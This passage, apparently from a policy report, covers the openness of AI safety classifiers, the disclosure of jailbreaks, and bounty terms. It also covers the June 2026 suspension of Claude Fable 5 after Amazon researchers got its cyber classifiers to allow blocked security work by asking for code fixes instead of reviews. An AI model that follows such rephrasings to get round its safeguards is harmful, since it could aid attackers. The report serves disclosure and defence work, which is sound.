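The usual argument for publishing how a classifier works is that more people will find more faults. The American standards body NIST relies on this when it chooses ciphers. Entrants must publish their full designs, and outside experts try to break them over several rounds. But Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly. A small company's classifier could be public for years without anyone competent looking at it.

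Openness is especially useful for correcting overblocking, because developers have less reason to look for it than for missed attacks, which may end up in the news. A wrongly blocked user often just leaves. The best-known example is Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity. François and colleagues recount that early versions rated comments as more toxic if they contained words such as "Black", "Muslim" or "gay". These words often appeared in abusive comments in the training data, so the classifier learned to treat them as signs of abuse. Researchers later found that the service also rated German text as more toxic than text in other languages.

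Outsiders could find both faults by sending in text and looking at the scores, without knowing the design, so the most helpful thing a developer can do for finding overblocking is let them see scores. Opening the training data helps most with explaining the overblocking, because the data shows whether the cause is, say, a shortage of harmless German examples or badly labelled ones.

Buyers also need published designs to compare products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) includes indicators for whether a developer discloses which model behaviours it permits, restricts and prohibits, and whether it offers customers protections against attack. These indicators measure disclosure rather than quality, so a developer could score well by clearly describing a poor filter. The description is still useful, because a customer who knows the filter is poor can add another.

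*Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, points out that model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, can lead offenders to vulnerable models as well as lead well-meaning customers to well-protected ones. This is a real drawback, but probably a small one for most products, since an offender can try several models and see which one complies. Ordinary customers are unlikely to run such tests before they buy. The larger problem, which the paper also raises, is that developers can still release models with no safeguards against producing this material.

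### Classifiers that anyone can download

Some developers have already published nearly everything about their classifiers. Meta offers its Llama Guard classifiers for download. The third version came in several sizes, supported eight languages, and could check both prompts and answers. OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) explains that, unlike an ordinary classifier, each model takes a written policy from the user, reasons about whether a text breaks it, and gives a verdict along with its reasoning. The licence allows free use and modification. The smaller model runs on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, according to TechInformed, so a small platform can afford to run it.

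When a classifier's weights are available, outsiders can check the developer's claims without asking permission. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) gave the smaller of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models a policy built from Llama Guard's 14 categories of harm and compared it with Llama Guard under several jailbreaks. The OpenAI model did better than Llama Guard, and the paper's own method did better still. The researchers had an interest in that last result, and they used Llama Guard, one of the systems being compared, to judge the outcomes. But anyone who doubts the ranking can download both classifiers and repeat the test, which nobody can do with the classifiers on Fable 5.

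OpenAI has been fairly frank about the limits of these models. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger one scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test of accuracy across several policies, against 43.2% for GPT-5. It also reports OpenAI's statement that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) lists hallucinated reasoning among the safety problems it covers, so a user who asks why the classifier blocked a post may get a plausible but wrong explanation.

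OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls the model's approach "bring-your-own-policy". The model is closer to Kerckhoffs's idea than most classifiers are, because its policy is separate from its weights. A platform can use the public weights, keep its policy private and rewrite the policy in an afternoon. But the policy is a poor key, because an attacker can guess most of what a policy on weapons will prohibit, and a jailbreak that stops the model from understanding a text will work under any policy.

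Developers release training data less often. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) presents a free filtering system and releases its classifier along with 97,000 Chinese examples. These include translated and adapted versions of five existing public collections, so an attacker probably learns little new from them. But researchers in other countries can use them to see what the developers count as harmful.

Open classifiers suit platforms that want to filter hate speech or harassment but can't build a filter themselves. Letting people run a private copy is a much more serious concern when the classifier blocks help with biological weapons. The developer of such a classifier can reasonably withhold the weights while publishing the list of prohibited uses, an outline of the architecture and the false positive rates.

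### Fable 5's four categories of cyber use

When Anthropic made Fable 5 available again in July 2026, it published the four categories into which it sorts cybersecurity requests, with examples of each.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems, exporting stolen data | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
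| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block "a large fraction" as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The first two categories differ in who benefits. Anthropic prohibits uses that help attackers far more than defenders, though it concedes that defenders regularly do some of what it prohibits, such as testing whether they can evade detection. High-risk dual use is everyday work for security professionals, and whether a request is legitimate depends on who is asking and what permission they have, which a classifier that reads only the conversation can't verify.

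Anthropic also lists subjects that these classifiers don't cover, including fraud without malware, cheating in games and bypassing CAPTCHAs. Separate classifiers handle some of these, and Anthropic considers others harmless. Such exclusions are easy to leave out of a document, but Stable Diffusion's users needed to know that its filter didn't cover violence.

The list is most useful for interpreting individual cases. If Fable 5 refuses to analyse a server log, the user knows it is a mistake and can report it, whereas if it refuses to write an exploit, the user knows the refusal is intended and needn't be reported.

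Anthropic's description is less useful for judging the classifier as a whole. Suppose a researcher sends 100 undisguised requests from each category. If 40 of the high-risk ones get through, the classifier clearly falls short of the description. If 40 of the low-risk ones get through, the researcher learns nothing about whether it works as intended, because "many" and "a large fraction" fit almost any result. Even 20 blocked requests in the benign category would be consistent with the description, which attributes such blocks to the safety margin. Anthropic has therefore made a testable promise to stop dangerous requests but has promised little about letting harmless ones through. It could fix this without revealing a threshold by stating roughly what share of ordinary requests it expects to block in each of the two lower categories.

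One boundary can also shift without any change by Anthropic. A software flaw belongs in the high-risk category only if other widely available models would miss it, so some requests should drop to low risk when a competitor releases a better model. Anthropic says that the list describes current intentions and that the classifiers may change. If Anthropic dated and archived each version, a researcher could match a test to the rules in force at the time.

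Attackers gain little from any of this. Somebody writing ransomware already assumes that Anthropic would like to stop them.

### A template for documenting filters

Even thorough documents are hard to compare when each developer chooses what to include. In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University gathered more than 45 specialists in San Francisco for the Columbia Convening, which led to a proposal for a standard template. François and colleagues published the template and filled it in for 20 filters in a report they updated in April 2025.

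The template has 16 fields. Six cover the filter's technical type, the risk it addresses, the kinds of input it handles, its languages, whether it checks prompts or answers, and the specific policies it covers. Others record what the developer has released and under what licence, whether the filter can run on the user's own machines, its size, its output format and how much text it can process at once. Further fields link to the source and record whether the filter gives reasons and how far users can customise it. The last field, performance, links to evaluation results.

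The completed table shows that 13 of the 20 filters work only in English, four come with their training data, and only two give a rationale for their verdicts. A developer building a product for Brazil could use the table to rule out most of the list in a minute instead of spending days reading.

The performance field is the template's weak point, because most entries only refer the reader to the developer's own model card, and developers use different tests. The template has no separate field for thresholds or false positives, although François and colleagues themselves advise developers to weigh false positives against missed harm when choosing a filter. The template was also designed for filters that people can download, so several fields, such as size and licence, matter less for a classifier built into a commercial model.

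A better template would require the false positive rate at the default threshold for each language and subject, measured on a shared set of harmless texts. It would also include a version date and a list of known failures, which Rando and colleagues asked for in 2022. Somebody running a German forum can learn from the current template that a filter supports German, but not whether it blocks more harmless posts in German than in English.

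## Reporting a jailbreak after it is found

Somebody will probably get past a classifier after release, however much its developer publishes about it. That person has to decide whom to tell, how much to reveal and when. Software researchers have faced the same decisions for decades, and most proposals for handling jailbreaks start from the procedure they settled on, coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

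### How researchers report a software flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the company that makes the program. The company reproduces the flaw to confirm it, then has time to repair it while the researcher keeps the details confidential. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives 90 days as the usual period. After that the researcher may publish.

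Under coordinated disclosure, the company can repair the flaw before criminals learn of it, the researcher gets credit, and customers learn that they need to install an update. The arrangement depends on a publication deadline, because a company that could postpone publication indefinitely would have less reason to repair the flaw quickly.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), a mostly typical example, covers ordinary software flaws in the company's websites and apps. Anthropic asks researchers for the steps needed to reproduce a flaw and for any plans to publish. In return, it promises to acknowledge the report within three business days, check it, and repair the flaw as far as feasible. It supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written notice. Unlike typical policies, it sets no deadline for that notice.

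If a flaw affects many companies, a coordinator can deal with all of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. It takes the report, works with each affected company on a fix, arranges a common embargo and publishes an advisory afterwards, so no single company can suppress the finding.

### What changes with a jailbreak

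A jailbreak may have no complete fix. In ordinary software, a programmer can often find the faulty lines of code and correct them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a machine-learning model is shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic, so its vulnerabilities are harder to pin down. Retraining a classifier may block the reported jailbreak but miss variants of it, as UK AISI expected after OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.6. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability of the model and will take a long time to fix. Because there is no clear point at which the repair is finished, it's hard to say when the confidentiality period should end.

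Confirming a jailbreak is also harder because it may work only some of the time. If a jailbreak works on 10% of attempts, a developer that tries it ten times has a 35% chance of seeing it fail every time and may close the report as a mistake. The developer would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Checking a repair takes even more attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate has fallen below 1%, the developer needs about 300 failed attempts in a row.

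The same jailbreak may work on several developers' models, and some developers will fix it faster than others. If three block it within two weeks and a fourth takes five months, publishing after 90 days leaves the fourth developer's model exposed. Waiting for the fourth rewards it for being slow. A single common deadline seems the least bad answer because it gives the slow developer a reason to speed up, but publishing on schedule could cause very serious harm if the jailbreak unlocks help with biological weapons.

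Finally, the evidence itself may be dangerous. A researcher can demonstrate a software flaw by making the target computer open a harmless program, but the obvious way to demonstrate a chemical weapons jailbreak is to send the instructions it produced. The reporter can redact them, but then the recipient can't judge whether they are correct. If the recipient is the developer, it is better to identify the conversation so that the developer can look it up in its own records. Coordinators and rival developers don't have those records, so they would have to run the jailbreak themselves.

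Even possessing evidence of a jailbreak may be a crime if it includes child sexual abuse material. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that few gave reporters any guidance about this.

### The British advice of September 2025

*From bugs to bypasses*, a post by UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), examines how far the procedure for reporting software vulnerabilities applies to AI safeguards. Rowe writes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the two bodies started from the NCSC's toolkit for software vulnerabilities and drew on UK AISI's experience of judging a Gray Swan contest.

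They concluded that much of the procedure is useful. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises their advice. A programme should have a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success. Before inviting reports, the developer should review its own safeguards and deal with known weaknesses. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique IDs.

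They also warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of staff time, that a developer with immature security might mishandle them, and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. An inbox that nobody reads may even make things worse, because people who write to it will think they have done their duty.

The British advice leaves open several questions that arise from the differences above: how developers should mitigate reported weaknesses, how to handle attacks that transfer between models, and how to judge severity without knowing where a model is in use. It also leaves open how public such programmes should be, so the magazine's headline shouldn't be read as support for publishing working jailbreaks. The advice settles how developers should receive reports, but it doesn't settle when anyone may publish their findings.

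### Proposals for protecting and routing reports

People who find jailbreaks outside a bounty usually break the developer's terms of service. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. American researchers could also be sued under laws against unauthorised computer access and bypassing copy protection. The paper's evidence on how these risks affect research comes mostly from informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, but the legal risk is clear from the terms themselves.

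"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" asks developers to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, the developer won't sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules, and will waive the terms that forbid such research. Under a technical safe harbor, the developer makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and offers an appeal when it does. In return, researchers report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep details confidential for the agreed period.

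Criminals might claim to be researchers. This matters little for the legal promise, because a court can look at what the person did, and somebody who built a weapon or sold the jailbreak would get no protection. It matters more for the technical promise, because banning suspicious accounts is itself a safeguard. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, or reviewing suspensions afterwards. Advance approval is safer for classifiers that guard against biological weapons, because an account wrongly left active can do damage before any review.

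A safe harbor covers only civil claims by the company that grants it, so it can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

In March 2025 a larger group of 34 authors extended these ideas to what happens after somebody finds a flaw. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises the proposals. Reporters would fill in a standard form with the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it violates and how often it occurs. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, the developer would then know how many attempts to make to reproduce it. Developers would expand their security bounties to cover safety flaws. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to every affected company and agency, set the confidentiality period for sensitive flaws and handle requests to extend it.

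### What existed by October 2026

Developers and researchers have put parts of these proposals into practice, but none of them completely.

In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard legal safe harbor that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). An organisation that adopts it treats good-faith AI research as authorised, refrains from legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports the researcher if somebody else sues. These terms are close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal. The announcement doesn't mention account suspensions or name any AI developer that has adopted the text. The safe harbor covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, so somebody testing one jailbreak on four companies' models would need all four to adopt it.

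Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but in May 2026 its public bounty for software flaws still used the company's own wording. Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith "in our sole determination". In 2024, Longpre and colleagues called removing this kind of clause the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. The promise offers limited protection to researchers whose findings embarrass the company, because the company can withdraw it by reinterpreting their motives.

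The standard report is available as FLARE-AI, a free web form that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues released on 1 July 2026. It requires six fields and offers up to 30, whereas the systems they surveyed had between 7 and 53. The form produces a machine-readable file, which the reporter can download, and the reporter chooses who receives it. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store a copy, which avoids creating a central collection of working attacks that someone could steal.

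Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say their flaw-reporting system is a demo and that its reports so far reach only a few organisations. They estimate that notifying a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more, so the system would save a lot of time if developers joined.

No dedicated Disclosure Coordination Center appears to have opened. Myers reported in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that its proposers were in talks about a pilot, but in August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for such a body. CERT/CC does part of the job. Its experts review reports from FLARE-AI and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. But CERT/CC can't make a developer respond, and many people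 who find jailbreaks have never heard of it.

Developers may also be telling each other more than they tell the public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. How much they use it is unknown, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence in their 2026 survey that developers share reports with competitors. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an alliance of more than 120 organisations is drafting another confidential channel, SAFE, but it is for security incidents and near misses involving AI, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined as of early August.

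Smaller companies are further behind. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

### What the current programmes allow

In late 2026, the options for someone who has found a jailbreak depend heavily on which model it affects and what it unlocks. The table compares only the terms for jailbreak reports, based on the companies' pages and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's survey of programmes.

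| Programme | Jailbreaks accepted | Payment | Confidentiality | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Universal ones, from accepted participants | Up to $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | Cyber jailbreaks, from anyone | None | No agreement to sign | Yes, once the timing is agreed |
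| Anthropic's public bounty for software flaws | None, though it gives an email address for them | None | No terms for jailbreaks | No terms for jailbreaks |
| OpenAI's private biology programme | Universal ones, from accepted participants | Up to $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| OpenAI's public safety bounty | None, as OpenAI handles them in private campaigns | None | No terms for jailbreaks | No terms for jailbreaks |
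| Google's, Meta's and SpaceXAI's programmes | None | None | No terms for jailbreaks | No terms for jailbreaks |

Anthropic's cyber programme comes closest to the procedure for reporting software vulnerabilities. Researchers may also report the same jailbreak to other affected companies, which the non-disclosure agreements for the biology bounties don't clearly allow. The programme has no published deadline, so "once the timing is agreed" could mean a long wait. A researcher who needs money would do better to look for biological jailbreaks.

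Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats cyber and biology differently because of outside pressure, since it opened the cyber programme after the American government intervened over Fable 5. That probably explains the timing, but the risks also differ. Defenders can patch software that a jailbroken model helps to attack, whereas nobody can quickly protect people against a new pathogen, so stricter confidentiality in biology is reasonable, at least for prompts and answers.

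People outside the bounties have much less guidance. Anthropic welcomes jailbreak reports by email, but its two policies give different addresses, and neither makes clear whether its safe harbor or three-day acknowledgement covers these reports. One policy expressly excludes red-teaming of the models from its scope. A researcher outside the bounty can still report a biological jailbreak to the company, contrary to what Barton-Cooper and Gleave say, but they are right that the researcher gets no clear promise in return.

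Google has argued that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, saying that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if Google is right about the work involved, that justifies a longer repair period, but it doesn't justify making people report a universal jailbreak with the thumbs-down button, one of Google's reporting routes, which gives no acknowledgement.

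SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, directs reports about its models to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon, and says he got only an automatic reply. This is one person's account, and he now campaigns for better reporting. The company may have acted on the report without telling him, but a reporter who hears nothing can't know that and may reasonably consider going public.

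Fear of liability may be one reason companies don't respond to jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a known risk could later help prove negligence. If so, a company that ignores a report is safer in court than one that investigates it and decides to do nothing, and liability rules would have to change before voluntary reporting inboxes worked well.

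### Whether to publish the technique

Some researchers skip private reporting and post their jailbreaks on social media. They may want attention, or they may think only publicity will get a flaw fixed. Their best argument is that developers control the private reporting channels. A bounty participant who signs a non-disclosure agreement and then disagrees with the company's verdict has no one to appeal to and can't show the evidence to anyone else.

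The case against publishing a working technique is stronger for jailbreaks than for software flaws. Customers need to hear about a software flaw because they have to install the update. A developer that runs a model on its own servers applies the fix for everyone, so its users don't need the details to protect themselves. Other developers need the details, but they can get them privately. Anybody can copy a published prompt and use it until the developer blocks it.

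Publication still has uses that private reporting can't replace. It lets customers compare products, helps researchers study why defences fail, and puts pressure on companies that ignore reports. Most of these uses don't require publishing the prompt. A researcher could publish which models were affected, what kind of request got through, how often it worked, how long the search took and how long the company needed to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar approach, in which non-disclosure agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but participants could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. Participants could also notify governments and other affected developers. Announcing that a jailbreak exists may encourage others to look for it, but the added risk is small because attackers already assume there is something to find.

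Publishing less leaves readers with less to check. The pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator, who has tried both approaches, publicly claimed in June 2026 to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic disputed. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* noted that neither side had fully disclosed the technical details, so outsiders couldn't tell who was right.

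In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a jailbreak that worked on all the leading models, but withheld it. The claim is unverified. If true, the jailbreak would go beyond anything FAR.AI's attacks achieved that month. The claim isn't absurd, given UK AISI's success against GPT-5.6, but "worked" could mean anything from one mildly improper answer on each model to detailed help with most requests in a prohibited domain. Nobody can tell which without the prompts or a description of the test.

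If the technique works as described, withholding it was the responsible choice. But Pliny would also lose nothing by withholding a technique that doesn't work, so the decision isn't evidence either way. Pliny could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt, a short code that is computed from the text but doesn't reveal it. That would later prove the text existed in July, though not that it worked.

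An independent test would settle how well the technique works on each model. Pliny could give the technique in confidence to a body such as UK AISI, which would try it on each model with questions Pliny hadn't seen and publish only the success rates. The affected developers would get the details at the same time. UK AISI already does this kind of testing under agreements with some developers. It would need similar access to the others' models, and Pliny would have to trust a government institute with the prompt.

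## Rating a jailbreak's severity and the Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026 a disagreement over whether a jailbreak was serious took a commercial AI model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic thought the finding was minor, and the US government treated it as a threat to national security. They had no agreed scale for rating its severity and no independent body to settle the dispute. Anthropic has since drafted a scale, which would have made the disagreement easier to describe but probably wouldn't have resolved it.

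### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, after outside testers had failed to find a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government hadn't objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

By Thursday, researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to do security work that its classifiers normally block. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. According to sources familiar with Amazon, Jassy told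 Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

The two sides describe the events of Friday 12 June differently. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) quotes a post by David Sacks, a White House adviser, saying that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks based the post on conversations with people inside and outside government. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, and didn't explain the threat. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for a withdrawal without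 saying much about why.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's "is-informed" letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Such letters tell a single company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The letter's wording, reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required a licence before any "foreign person" anywhere could have either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone.

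### What the Amazon researchers found

The most detailed public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities. She appears to have been the only outside expert to read the report. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had asked for her review, so she wasn't a referee chosen by both sides.

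In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris argues that this wasn't a bypass, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day.

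Anthropic's description of the finding changed slightly. On 12 June, its officials told the government that the finding didn't demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. By 30 June, Anthropic was calling it a bypass, though a borderline one that reached only into the safety margin. The later description seems more accurate. The classifiers blocked a request in one wording but allowed much the same work in another, so the technique is a jailbreak by the usual definition, though not necessarily a dangerous one.

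Anthropic's main evidence that the jailbreak wasn't dangerous is a comparison with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes cover only the flaws in Amazon's report, so they are convincing about those flaws but less so about the technique. If the test code contains only easy flaws, a weak model and a very strong one will get similar results. The technique's severity depends on whether the same request would have worked on code with a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find. If it had, a correct repair would have shown the attacker where the flaw was, and the classifier may have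 had no way of telling from the request how difficult the flaw would be. Anthropic could have tried the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 had found, and published how many Fable 5 repaired.

### The government's reasons and Amazon's silence

Sacks argued that if a bypass lets people operate a cyberweapon, it is hard to call it anything but serious. His argument assumes that the bypass gave access to Mythos's full abilities, which Anthropic disputes. Lutnick's letter raised a broader concern, warning of use by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters report summarised by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*.

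The government may have had more evidence than the Amazon report. Cybersecurity News (2026) attributes the concerns to both Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency (NSA). AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, a summary of a WIRED article, says the NSA reportedly found its own ways to disable Fable 5's safeguards. Both accounts are second-hand. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company understood that the government had been shown one potential jailbreak and had given Anthropic only verbal evidence of it. If the NSA did have a broader bypass, the comparison with weaker models doesn't address that bypass.

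The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. A source told Semafor that officials also suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, although Anthropic says the White House never raised this when the two discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pressing for export controls before Fable 5 came out.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that no interagency review took place and that Kessler, when asked who had done the analysis, pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. According to Anthropic, however, CAISI's researchers consider both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they already thought so on 12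 June, it is hard to see how their assessment supported the order, but they may have reached that view later. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the assessment.

More than a hundred security experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to Techzine's *Fix this code*. Moussouris, one of the signers, acknowledges that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report. The letter shows how much defenders value these models, but it is weak evidence about what the jailbreak could do.

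Amazon has said very little. Its spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. When Fable 5 returned, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, published *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, by its security chief, Amy Herzog. She wrote that the most important job of the guardrails is to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research", and that Amazon's red team had helped Anthropic improve them. The post does not describe the original finding or rate its severity. Amazon also had a commercial interest in reassuring customers, since it was about to resume selling access to the model.

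### The repair and its price

Officials reportedly at first demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass, which are probably impossible to build. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof was published the same month by a scientist at NIST, part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

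The government settled for less. Anthropic worked with officials to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Resilient Cyber states that CAISI verified this figure, but Anthropic's post says only that CAISI viewed the safeguards in general favourably. On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Lutnick's statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to the risks "now presented" by the models without explaining what had changed.

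The 99% figure applies to one specific technique. Anthropic gives no figures for close variants or for the extra false positives in routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had warned that any attempt at a fix would make the model worse for defenders. If Anthropic's account is right, the fix mistakenly blocks more programming work in order to stop a technique that gave attackers nothing new.

A flagged request falls back to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own tests found the same vulnerabilities. Someone repeating Amazon's experiment might therefore get much the same result from the older model. The fix reduces risk only if the technique would also have worked on harder flaws that Opus 4.8 misses. Anthropic may have been right to take that precaution, but it doesn't fit well with the claim that there was nothing to worry about.

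### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic is drafting its jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, the programme through which it gives Mythos to organisations for defensive work. The draft Anthropic published in July scores each one on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or much faster work by experts, with severe consequences |
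| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a confidential report | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

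Capability gain is about how much hacking skill a jailbreak supplies, while ease of weaponization is about how much skill with language models an attacker needs to use it. A jailbreak can rate high on the first and low on the second if it takes very clever prompting but then does work that would impress a professional hacker. Capability gain is lower if the jailbreak produces many answers and only an expert can pick out the ones that work, because the attacker still needs hacking expertise.

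Assessors add up the four scores to get an initial Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. Mitchell (2026) gives two of the draft's examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and an example of a common database attack taken from ordinary tutorials is CJS-0.

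If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is. Otherwise, assessors may raise the level calculated from the sum but never lower it. They might raise it because one output is very dangerous, no quick fix exists, or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with other known weaknesses.

### The same answer in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with a hypothetical case in which someone jailbreaks a model and it finds Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021.

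In the first two versions of the example, it is December 2021 and no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. The model has given the attacker a way into a huge number of systems, so the capability gain is large. If the technique finds only this flaw, it scores zero for breadth, and the sum understates the danger. The rule about raising the level helps here, because Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find flaw in widely deployed software as a reason to apply the rule.

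In the third version, the jailbreak happens today and the model gives the same answer. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The rule against lowering a level allows this, because it only prevents assessors from overriding a calculation, and this lower level comes from a new calculation.

The example makes sense if the rating measures the harm a jailbreak adds. But it means that a jailbreak can become less severe without any repair, so a CJS level needs a date.

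### Where the scale could go wrong

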